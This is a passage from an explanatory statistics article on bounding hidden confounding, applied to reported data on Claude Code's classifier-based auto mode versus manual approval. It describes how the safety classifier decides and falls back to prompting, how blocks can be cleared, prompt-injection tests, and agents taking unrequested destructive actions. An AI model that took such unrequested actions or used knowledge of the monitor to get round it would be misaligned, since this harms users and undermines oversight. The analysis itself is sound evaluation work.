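because multiplying out both sides leaves only p₀ < p₁. The gene would therefore have to be more unevenly spread between smokers and non-smokers than the cancer is. It would also have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least the observed ratio, since the top of the fraction is never more than a and the bottom is never less than 1.

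The same reasoning can sometimes show that a safeguard works. In the reversed hypothetical example, where developers avoided the safeguard for hazardous work, the unprotected group had 3.78 times as many incidents as the protected one. If the safeguard did nothing, the hazard would have to be at least 3.78 times as common among unprotected deployments to explain that gap, but it was only three times as common. Someone who knew how much more common it was could conclude that the safeguard prevented some incidents, even without knowing how dangerous the hazard was.

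Cornfield's argument was persuasive because the association was so strong. If a safeguard halves incidents, the incident rate without it is only twice the rate with it, and a hazard could plausibly be twice as common in one group of deployments as in the other.

### The Ding–VanderWeele bound

Cornfield's conditions set a minimum for each strength separately. Ding and VanderWeele combined the two strengths into a single limit. As before, a is the number of times riskier the most hazardous kind of deployment is than the least hazardous. Let b be the number of times more common the hazard is in one group than in the other. The bias factor is then at most

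B = ab / (a + b − 1)

For a yes-or-no hazard, the limit B follows from the earlier formula. If p₁ = bp₀, the factor rises with p₀. Since p₁ cannot exceed 1, p₀ cannot exceed 1/b. When p₀ = 1/b, the factor equals a/[1 + (a − 1)/b], which simplifies to B. Ding and VanderWeele proved that the limit also holds for hazards with many levels and for several hazards at once, however they interact. In that case, a is the ratio of the risk under the riskiest combination to the risk under the safest, and b is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares of any one combination.

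With a = 5 and b = 3, B is 15/7, or 2.14. The actual factor in the example was smaller, 1.89, because only 60% of the protected deployments were hazardous, while B covers the case where all of them are. If the analyst does not know which group had more of the hazard, an observed ratio of 0.94 is compatible with true ratios from 0.94/2.14 to 0.94 × 2.14, or 0.44 to 2.02, so the safeguard may prevent more than half of all incidents or double them. Among the 10,000 protected deployments, it may have prevented as many as 216 incidents or caused as many as 86. Chance widens the range further. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.77 to 1.16, and applying the same factor to its ends gives 0.36 to 2.49.

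| Assumed strengths | B | True ratios compatible with an observed 0.94 | True ratios compatible with an observed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.84 to 1.06 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| a = 2, b = 2 | 1.33 | 0.71 to 1.26 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| a = 5, b = 3 | 2.14 | 0.44 to 2.02 | 0.23 to 1.07 |
| a = 5, b = 5 | 2.78 | 0.34 to 2.62 | 0.18 to 1.39 |
| a = 10, b = 10 | 5.26 | 0.18 to 4.97 | 0.10 to 2.63 |

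A hazard that doubles the risk and is twice as common in one group could not fully explain an observed halving of incidents, but the hazard in the example is just large enough that it could. Ding and VanderWeele recommend publishing a table like this one, with some extreme values included, so that readers can judge for themselves which values are plausible.

The title of their paper needs careful reading. We can state which values of a and b could explain a result away without making any assumption, but saying that the true values are smaller is an assumption, and the logs cannot confirm it.

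### The E-value

The E-value reduces the table to one number. It is the strength that a hidden confounder would need if a and b were equal and the confounder only just explained the whole result. Let R be the observed risk ratio, turned upside down if it is below 1. Setting a = b = E and B = R gives E²/(2E − 1) = R, and solving for E gives

E = R + √[R(R − 1)]

For an observed ratio of 0.5, R is 2 and the E-value is 3.41. For the ratio of 0.26 in the reversed example, the E-value is 7.0. One early study of smoking found a ratio of 10.73, which gives an E-value of 20.95, or 15.52 if the confounder only has to bring the lower end of the confidence interval down to 1. Ding and VanderWeele also point out that a gene with both strengths at 10.73 would meet Cornfield's conditions but still leave a true ratio of at least 1.91.

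A hazard can explain away a ratio of 0.5 even if one of its two strengths is below the E-value of 3.41, as long as the other is high enough. If a = 5, for example, b needs to be only 2.67. The E-value is one point on a curve of such combinations, and the developer's actual reason may lie anywhere on that curve.

For the observed ratio of 0.94, the E-value is 1.31, so a weak confounder could account for the small apparent benefit. But a company considering dropping the safeguard needs to know how strong a confounder would have to be to hide a large benefit. Making a true ratio of 0.5 appear as 0.94 requires a bias factor of 1.89, and substituting 1.89 for R in the E-value formula gives 3.18. A low E-value therefore shows that the evidence for an effect is fragile, but it is not evidence that the safeguard does nothing.

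Because the E-value takes seconds to calculate, researchers often report it with little thought about what the confounder might be. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis reviewed how papers used it and documented misuse. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accepted that finding but noted that 52 of the 69 comparison papers in the review apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They proposed addressing the misuse with better reporting guidelines.

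The crudest misuse of E-values is to treat a fixed threshold as proof of causation. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, which links cannabis to birth defects, relies on a rule that E-values above 1.25 generally indicate causation. A risk ratio of just 1.04 has an E-value of about 1.25, so almost any association would count as causal under that rule. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* is a milder case. It reports E-values of 3.08 and 2.12 for its two main findings and treats them as evidence that the findings are robust. But the second E-value falls to 1.16 when calculated for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1, so a very weak confounder could make that interval include no effect.

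Another objection is that the formula assumes a worst case. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) points out that some E-value analyses assume the confounder is equally strongly associated with the treatment and the outcome, and is present in everyone who received the treatment. Real confounders usually cause less bias. If one multiplies the risk by 3.41 and is present in 34% of one group and 10% of the other, the bias factor is about 1.47, below the 2 needed to explain away a halving of the risk. The E-value is therefore the lowest strength, shared by both associations, that could explain away the result, and a confounder of that strength often would not.

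The formula also does not account for how carefully the analyst matched. Two studies with a ratio of 0.5 have the same E-value even if one matched on fifty covariates and the other on none. The strengths a and b refer to the confounding left after matching, which is likely to differ between the two studies, but only a reader who examines the covariates will notice.

### A proposal to use E-values for automation risk

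*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* brings the E-value to AI deployments. The proposal, by Srivastava and Sah, splits the expected loss from a decision into three parts:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. Human approval is meant to reduce P(H | F, A). Srivastava and Sah propose to measure this reduction by comparing harm in more and less automated systems and reporting an E-value for the ratio. They leave the data collection to future work, and suggest a target of more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, to detect a threefold difference reliably. A ratio of 3 has an E-value of 5.45.

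Unreported incidents are a separate problem and need their own bounds. In the registry of disclosed agent incidents, the share of records with realised harm was almost seven times as high for fully autonomous agents as for those that needed approval. That ratio depends heavily on which events came to light, even though its E-value would be about 13, which looks very robust. A selection effect like this can create a large ratio without any unrecorded developer choice, and a high E-value does not rule it out.

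### Rosenbaum's Γ for matched pairs

For matched pairs, Paul Rosenbaum developed a measure that concerns only the developer's choice. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) defines this measure, Γ (capital gamma), as an upper limit on the ratio between two units' odds of treatment when their recorded covariates are identical. If Γ is 1, matching has worked perfectly and each member of a pair was equally likely to have the safeguard. If Γ is 2, an unrecorded reason may have made one member's odds of having it up to twice the other's.

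Only the discordant pairs, in which exactly one member had an incident, affect the comparison. If the safeguard does nothing, the same member would have had the incident whichever of the two was protected. The chance that this member was the unprotected one is 1/2 if both had equal odds of being protected, and at most Γ/(1 + Γ) if their odds differ by a factor of Γ.

Imagine 100 discordant pairs, 70 of which have the incident on the unprotected side. For each Γ, the analyst calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven if the safeguard were useless and the hidden bias as unfavourable as Γ allows:

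| Γ | Highest chance that the incident is on the unprotected side | Chance of 70 or more out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.025 |
| 1.6 | 62% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 86% | more than 0.99 |

At the usual one-sided 5% level, the finding remains statistically significant up to a Γ of about 1.6. With 1,000 discordant pairs and the same 70% split, that limit would rise only to about 2.1. No amount of data could raise it above 2.33 (70/30), because a bias of that size would produce the 70% split even if the safeguard had no effect.

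The hidden hazard in the first hypothetical example has a Γ of 6, because the odds of having the safeguard are 3 among hazardous deployments (6,000 with it and 2,000 without) and 0.5 among the others (4,000 with it and 8,000 without). To rule out a bias of that strength in the safeguard's favour, the analyst would need at least 92 of the 100 incidents to be in deployments without the safeguard.

That requirement is stricter than the example calls for. Γ places no limit on how strongly the hidden reason is linked to incidents, so the calculation allows for a hazard that determines which member of a pair has the incident, while the hazard in the example only multiplies the risk by five. In the reversed version, where the safeguard does nothing, about 66% of the discordant pairs would have the incident on the unprotected side, compared with the 86% that a Γ of 6 allows. An analyst who can defend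 a limit on a should use it, and the Ding–VanderWeele bound makes that possible.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Rosenbaum's Γ compares two deployments with each other, while the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, compares each deployment with the average for deployments with the same recorded covariates. Its parameter Λ (capital lambda) is the largest factor by which the odds of protection given the hidden facts can differ from the odds given the recorded covariates alone. In the example, the overall odds are 1, since half of all deployments have the safeguard. Hazardous deployments have odds of 3 and the others 0.5, so Λ is 3 and Γ is 6. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) shows that a marginal model with limit Λ implies a Γ of at most Λ².

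The model is convenient for analysts who weight deployments rather than pair them. In the example, ordinary weighting gives each unprotected deployment a weight of 1. The correct weights are 3 for hazardous deployments and 0.5 for the rest. With these weights, the 180 unprotected incidents become 3 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 340, which is the number the protected group would have had without the safeguard. An analyst who cannot see the hazard can try every set of weights between 1/3 and 3 that still averages 1. The highest total is 540 incidents, with a weight of 3 on every deployment that had an incident. The lowest is 60, with a weight of 1/3 on each. The true ratio must then lie between 170/540 and 170/60, or 0.31 and 2.83.

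This range is wider than the earlier 0.44 to 2.02 because the marginal model, like Γ, does not limit how dangerous the hazard is. When incidents are rare, the model amounts to dividing and multiplying the ratio by Λ to get the ends of the range. B also equals Λ when b is 3 and a is infinite.

Statisticians found the tightest possible bounds for Tan's model only in 2023 and for the Ding–VanderWeele parameters in 2024, according to *Challenges in Statistics*. In *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) narrow the range further with an instrument, a variable that affects whether developers adopt the safeguard but has no other link to incidents, such as a provider's change of default.

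*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) adds a second parameter, so that the limit Λ need not hold for every deployment. This is useful because a team that has just had a serious near miss may be almost certain to adopt approval, and no finite Λ describes that. But when incidents are rare, allowing such exceptions makes the possible bias much larger. If 100 of the 10,000 protected deployments adopted the safeguard for reasons that nobody can bound, they could account for up to 100 of the missing incidents, compared with 180 incidents in the whole unprotected group.

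### Bounds with no limit on the confounder

An analyst can bound the safeguard's effect without assuming any limit on the hidden reason's influence, because each deployment either has an incident or does not. If nobody had used the safeguard, the 10,000 unprotected deployments would still have had their 180 incidents, and the other 10,000 could have had anywhere from 0 to 10,000. The overall risk would therefore have been between 0.9% and 50.9%. If everybody had used it, the same argument gives a range of 0.85% to 50.85%. The safeguard's average effect across all 20,000 deployments is therefore between −50.05 and +49.95 percentage points.

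These bounds are always 100 percentage points wide and always include zero, so an analyst can never tell from the logs whether a safeguard helps or harms without further assumptions. The bounds show how much of any firmer conclusion comes from those assumptions. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) describes a way to move gradually from the ordinary estimate to the worst-case bounds. The analyst chooses a share θ of the population in which confounding may be of any strength, from 0, which gives the ordinary estimate, to 1, which gives the worst-case bounds.

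### Benchmarking against recorded covariates

Each of these methods gives the analyst a number, such as a Γ of 1.6 or an E-value of 3.41, but no obvious way to tell whether developers' unrecorded reasons are that strong. Analysts usually compare those reasons with a recorded factor. In the earlier example with production access, leaving access out of the matching moves the ratio from 0.5 to 1.375, a bias factor of 2.75. Production access multiplies the risk by 8 and is four times as common in the protected group, so B is 2.91. If an unrecorded reason might be just as strong, the matched ratio of 0.5 is compatible with true ratios from 0.17 to 1.45. To claim that approval works, the analyst would have to argue that nothing that important is missing from the log.

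Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, made this comparison precise for linear regression. They measure a confounder by the share of the remaining variation it explains, in the treatment and in the outcome. Their robustness value is the share it would have to explain in both to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½[√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

Here f is the estimate's t-value divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom, both of which appear in standard regression output. Their example is a survey from Darfur, in which people who had been injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. Being female was probably the strongest influence on whom the attackers targeted within a village, and an equally strong hidden confounder would explain 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of the remaining variation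 in injury. Both figures are below 13.9%, so such a confounder could not explain the whole result.

Cinelli and Hazlett warn that informal versions of this exercise can mislead even when the researcher judges the relative strengths correctly, because omitting a confounder also distorts how strong the comparison covariates appear. Their formal bounds correct for this distortion. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) extends the approach to weighted regressions, including those that use weights from matching.

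The correction does not help if the comparison covariate is a poor guide to what is missing. The Darfur argument depends on knowing how the attackers chose their victims. Cinelli and Hazlett say that their bounds are most useful to researchers who can credibly claim to have measured the most important determinants of the treatment or the outcome. An analyst of deployment logs often has reason to believe that the logs omit those determinants. Providers log the model, the tools and the size of the account because their systems need those fields. Developers decide whether to require approval after watching the agent fail in testing, or after a near miss, and they rarely log either.

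Suppose the only recorded covariate is account size. Large accounts make up 55% of the protected group and 45% of the unprotected group, and they have twice the risk of other accounts. Leaving account size out changes the ratio by a factor of 1.07. Using this as a benchmark, the analyst might conclude that with a hidden reason of similar strength, the true ratio behind an observed 0.94 would be between 0.88 and 1.01. But if the hidden hazard from the first example is also present, the true ratio is 0.5. In the original version of that example, all 20,000 records were identical, so leaving out any covariate would change nothing, and the benchmark would give the analyst no sign of bias.

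According to *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), benchmarks don't limit how strong the real confounder could be unless researchers make a strong assumption that it is interchangeable with the recorded covariates. Even "as strong as" is ambiguous because, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes, there are many ways to define the relative importance of observed and unobserved variables, and each leads to a different robustness check.

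A strong link between the covariates and adoption is also a warning sign. In *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) compare two simulated studies with similar estimates (3.48 and 3.32) and nearly identical robustness values (0.833 and 0.838). In both, the recorded covariate is an imperfect stand-in for a hidden confounder, but it predicts the treatment much better in the first. They show that the remaining bias grows with the strength of that link, relative to the variation in treatment that the covariate leaves unexplained, so the first study deserves less trust. For agents, permissions may be an imperfect stand-in for the underlying hazard. If permissions predict approval very well, the developers were probably responding to that hazard, and matching on permissions adjusts for it only in part.

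Using a recorded confounder as a benchmark for hidden ones can make a biased estimate look reliable, as a test at Microsoft shows. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that some users switched on themselves and others received in a randomised experiment. Their best estimate from the voluntary users was that the feature reduced the outcome it targeted by 54%, but the reduction in the experiment was 43%. To bring the estimate to zero, a hidden confounder would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both adoption and the outcome. No recorded covariate predicted this outcome well, so Young and Dillon took their benchmark from the strongest confounder of a different outcome. A hidden confounder of that strength would have moved the estimate by only about one percentage point, but the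 actual error was eleven. For the other outcome, the same analysis made the estimate look fragile even though it agreed with the experiment.

The test was a poor guide to accuracy because it measured how far the estimate was from no effect. An estimate can be badly overstated even when it would take strong confounding to explain it away entirely. In the reversed example, the observed ratio of 0.26 had an E-value of 7.0, but the true ratio was 0.5. Young and Dillon recommend checking estimates against other values that matter, such as the cost of the treatment. If approval is worth the staff time only when it prevents at least 20% of incidents, the analyst should calculate how much confounding would move the ratio to 0.8 instead of 1. A confounder with both strengths at 2.58 could move an observed ratio of 0.5 to 0.8, while moving it to 1 would require strengths of 3.41.

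Incident rates from before adoption can be a better benchmark for the bias than a weak covariate. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) describes how to bound confounding after treatment begins by the amount visible beforehand. If no shop used approval in March, and those that turned it on in April had 1.5 times the March incident rate of similar shops, then developers' unrecorded reasons were already associated with a bias factor of 1.5. The analyst can then calculate how a factor of 1.5 or 2 would change the April result. This benchmark captures private knowledge that no covariate records, as long as that knowledge concerns a lasting hazard. It fails if the March incidents prompted adoption, because the March difference is then partly bad luck that would not have continued into April.

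## A real case: automatic and manual approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares two safeguards in real use, approval of the agent's actions by people and approval by a classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Anthropic cited these figures in August 2026, when it announced that the classifier would become the default for most subscribers. The ratio between the two rates depends on how sessions were flagged, who had chosen the classifier, and what counted as harm.

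### Two ways to approve an action

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, a classifier checks actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without a check. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and decides whether an action could do damage and whether the user authorised it. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence the decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

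Automatic and manual approval are both safeguards, so the risk ratio compares approval by a classifier with approval by a person. Automatic sessions are treated as the protected deployments.

Many users had configured Claude Code to show them fewer prompts. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on. A "manual" session may therefore include dangerous commands that nobody was asked to approve. The comparison is still useful to a company choosing a default, because it describes manual approval as people actually use it, but it is much less informative for a developer who reads every command.

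### The flagged sessions

Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that allowed it to use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, a reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible damage across a whole company scored 10. The 6.3% and 2.4% are the shares of sessions with unrequested harm at severity 7 or above. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested.

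The risk ratio is 2.4/6.3, or 0.38, and its E-value is about 4.7, so only a strong confounder could explain the whole difference. But Anthropic doesn't describe any matching on task, user or repository, so the ratio still reflects differences that matching would have removed, including some that Anthropic could find in its own records.

Anthropic does not give the number of sessions either, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each group, the 95% interval would be about 0.24 to 0.60, and the E-value for the end nearer to 1 would be 2.7. The interval would be wider if a few heavy users accounted for many of the sessions.

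### How a session entered the pool

An E-value does not cover selection, and these were flagged sessions. The share of them that contained harm depends on three quantities:

share with harm = harm rate × share of harmful sessions flagged / share of all sessions flagged

Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flags every harmful one. The table shows how different true harm rates can produce the same published percentages.

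| | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share with harm | True risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 100 | 1,490 | 6.3% | |
| Automatic, less harm | 38 | 1,550 | 2.4% | 0.38 |
| Automatic, equal harm | 100 | 4,070 | 2.4% | 1 |
| Automatic, twice the harm | 200 | 8,130 | 2.4% | 2 |

If harm is equal in both modes, 100 of the 1,590 flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 100 of the 4,170 flagged automatic sessions (2.4%) are harmful. The classifier looks more than twice as safe as manual approval only because the pipeline flagged more harmless automatic sessions. The same distortion could arise even if a coin flip had decided each session's mode, because no confounder is involved.

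The classifier itself could cause such a difference. A blocked command leaves a trace of something dangerous the agent tried to do, and a safety pipeline might well flag the session, which then counts as harmless because the command never ran. Such sessions enlarge the denominator and make the classifier look better, whereas counting blocked attempts as incidents, as discussed earlier, made approval look worse than it was. (Refusals by users would have the same effect in manual sessions, but people refuse less often.) At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial by the classifier. In the row with equal harm, the pipeline flags 2,580 more harmless automatic sessions than manual ones, or 2.6% of all automatic sessions. If denials were as common in the pool as at Gusto, flagging about a quarter of the sessions that contained one would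 be enough to produce this difference.

The share of harm that gets detected could also differ between automatic and manual sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions and identified failures through developers' pushback, which depends on somebody noticing. Anthropic does not say what triggers its flags. If user complaints are among the triggers, the pipeline will find less of the harm in sessions that people leave to run alone, which are more likely to be automatic. The classifier in the row with 38 harmful sessions could then have no advantage over manual approval, because 100 sessions could have gone wrong and the pipeline found only 38 of them.

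These errors could also make the benefit look smaller than it is. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing, for each mode, the number of flagged sessions and the number of all eligible sessions, and by grading a random sample of the sessions the pipeline passed over.

The restriction to accounts that share data matters less for the ratio. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may train on their data, while Team, Enterprise and API customers are excluded unless they opt in. The pool therefore probably consisted mostly of individual subscribers, and the result may not carry over to companies. The restriction would bias the comparison only if the people who share data differed between the two modes in a way that affected harm.

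### Who had chosen auto mode

In May and June, auto mode was still optional. Anthropic introduced it in March as a research preview on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and made it generally available only in July. Max subscribers got it in April, on the model Opus 4.7 (Anthropic release notes, 2026). Pro subscribers, who pay less, got it in the week of 18 May, when Anthropic also added support for the model Sonnet 4.6 (*Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). For more than two weeks of the period, Pro subscribers could therefore contribute only manual sessions to the pool.

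The mix of models was changing at the same time. Opus 4.8 became the default for Max and several other kinds of account in the last week of May, according to later notes from Anthropic (2026). If the use of auto mode grew over the two months, as seems likely, a larger share of automatic than of manual sessions ran on the newer model. That makes the classifier look better if newer models make fewer serious mistakes, and worse if users trust them with more dangerous work. Anthropic could remove these differences by matching on plan, model and week.

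Matching on users' reasons would be much harder. At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where an agent has little to damage. People who followed that advice kept manual approval for work on live systems, where most harm at severity 7 would occur. Suppose 21% of manual sessions and 8% of automatic ones could reach a production system, and serious harm was impossible in all the others. The risk ratio would be 8/21, or 0.38, even if the two safeguards were equally good. This imbalance of 2.6 to 1 is well below the E-value of 4.7, but it is enough because the risk without production access is zero, so there is no upper limit on how many times greater the risk is with access. This hidden difference between the groups seems the most likely to matter, since the severity threshold selects the incidents it affects.

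Early adopters' experience could bias the comparison in the same direction. People who try an optional feature early probably know the product well and give it clearer instructions. Anthropic found that sessions succeeded more often when the user had more domain expertise, although the difference between intermediate and expert users was modest. Early adopters may also have had more backups and other protections. For example, according to the software company Hyrax, Gusto sends the agent's traffic with outside tools through a proxy that applies its own checks before auto mode evaluates anything. Gusto's sessions may not be in the pool, but an individual subscriber with similar protections would make the classifier look more effective than it is.

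Other choices would make auto mode look less effective. Anthropic built it mainly for people who would otherwise skip permission checks. If they were the ones who adopted it, the automatic group would contain many careless users, and the most careful reviewers would have stayed with manual approval. Users who switched after approving something disastrous without reading it would have the same effect, if the mistake was a sign of risky work or poor habits.

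Auto mode also lets people leave long jobs running unattended. Longer sessions carry more risk, so measuring incidents per session makes the classifier look less effective. That added risk is a confounder only if users would have run the same jobs with manual approval. The change of default in August allows a better comparison because it moved people who had never chosen auto mode into it.

Some sessions use both modes, because users can switch partway through and repeated blocks return an automatic session to manual prompts. Anthropic does not explain how it classified these sessions. If a session counts as manual once the prompts return, the sessions in which the agent tried hardest to do something dangerous move from the automatic group to the manual group.

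### What counted as unrequested

A user can authorise a risky action in either mode, but the authorisation looks different in the transcript. In manual mode, the user clicks to approve the command. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's current documentation, the user can get past many blocks by telling the agent that the action is allowed, as long as the message names the action and what makes it dangerous. A grader looking for explicit requests will find the typed message but may not count the click. The same deliberate decision would then be graded as unrequested harm in manual mode and requested harm in auto mode.

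A modest number of such cases would change the comparison. For every 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode, the published figures imply 63 manual and 24 automatic sessions with serious unrequested harm. If users had read and wanted the action in 15 of the 63, only 48 would remain, and the ratio of automatic to manual would be 0.5.

The grader may also share the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's history. The grader made nearly the same judgement when it scored how explicitly the user had asked for an action. If it made the same mistake, it would treat the actions that the classifier had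 wrongly allowed as authorised.

If the grader finds 90% of the serious unrequested harm in manual sessions but only half of it in automatic ones, the corrected shares would be 7.0% and 4.8%, and the ratio would be 0.69. Human readers could check whether the grader misses more in one mode by grading a sample from each, with the permission mode hidden as far as the transcript allows.

### The planted commands

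The same announcement describes a controlled study that avoids most of these problems. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what was being measured.

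People stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people had approved and allowed 6 that people had stopped. The remaining counts follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
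| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person and the classifier both judged each command, so there was no need to match it with a similar one. This was possible because a planted command does no damage and stays the same, so the classifier can judge it after a person has. Users' reasons for choosing a mode cannot affect the result. The study is strong evidence that the classifier stops far more of the obviously dangerous commands than testers working in these conditions do.

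It also suggests that adding a person to the classifier would help little if the person still had to answer every prompt. The two together stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might read them more carefully, but the study did not test that.

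The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic interprets the decline as people doing worse as a session goes on. Some of the decline may instead come from differences between testers, since those who click through without reading reach 50 prompts sooner. Placing the planted command at random would not remove this bias unless every tester worked through the same number of prompts.

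Fatigue is still a plausible explanation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of code written by AI agents left 28% fewer comments as their approval rates rose. It favours habit as the cause but does not rule out a reasonable increase in trust. Anthropic also cites the figure that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of inattention than the tester study, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if only 3% were worth refusing.

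### Why the study gives no incident rate

The rate of serious harm per session is roughly the product of three quantities:

harm per session = dangerous commands proposed × share let through × chance that one let through does serious harm

The study measured the share of dangerous commands that were let through, which was 86.4% for people and 11.0% for the classifier, a ratio of 0.13. Each session had one dangerous command by design, and none of these commands could do harm. In real use, the number of dangerous commands and the damage they do may both differ between manual and automatic approval.

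The ratio among flagged sessions was 0.38, about three times as high. If both ratios were accurate, automatic sessions would have to propose about three times as many dangerous commands as manual ones, or the commands that got through would have to do more damage. Longer sessions could account for some of the difference. Real commands may also be harder for the classifier to judge than the planted ones, or people may be more careful with their own work. Automatic sessions would have to propose 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as manual ones to cancel the classifier's advantage, assuming the share let through stayed the same and each command carried the same risk.

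The testers may have been less careful than developers at work because they had no code of their own to lose, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may also have made them more careful. The net effect on the 13.6% is unknown.

The classifier's 89% also applies to clear dangers. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what employees wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Each action was in the set because an employee had refused it or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. It therefore can't be used to judge whether the classifier or a person is better at catching such actions.

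### Caveats and outside evidence

Anthropic does not present auto mode as a replacement for careful review. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its documentation says the mode "does not guarantee safety". The engineering account calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The company's claim is about an average user who clicks through prompts. The tester study fits that claim better than it would fit one about human approval at its best.

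The announcement also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That is a good result for the whole system but little evidence of the classifier's contribution, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09% without the safeguard. At that rate, a model with no safeguard would have roughly an even chance of resisting all 720 attempts.

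The programmer Simon Willison (2026) responded on his blog the day after the announcement. He accepted that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constantly asking them to confirm. He pointed out that 11% of the planted commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, the risk that worries him more.

Two independent tests found many more failures on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a fundamentally different workload. Neither their 81% nor the testers' 13.6% is an incident rate, because Ji and colleagues made their tasks ambiguous on purpose.

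In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 682 coding tasks that each carried a specific risk of harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval at all, a ratio of 0.75. The share of tasks completed without harm was also lower with auto mode, at 44.0% compared with 57.4%. Every task ran both ways, so no developer's choice could bias the result. However, the auto mode runs used Claude Code, while the runs without approval used other software to operate the agent, and that difference could bias it. The classifier also ran on an OpenAI model, so the figures may not describe the product Anthropic's customers use. Neither test included people approving actions, so neither can confirm or refute the claim that the classifier does better than they do.

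## Other published comparisons: access controls, medical devices, robotaxis and agent cohorts

Anthropic could at least read the sessions it compared. Most other published comparisons rely on interviews, recall notices or crash reports, which tend to describe the harm in more detail than the safeguard. One exception is a study of 200 agents in a test environment, where the researchers logged every command.

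### Access controls in companies that had a breach

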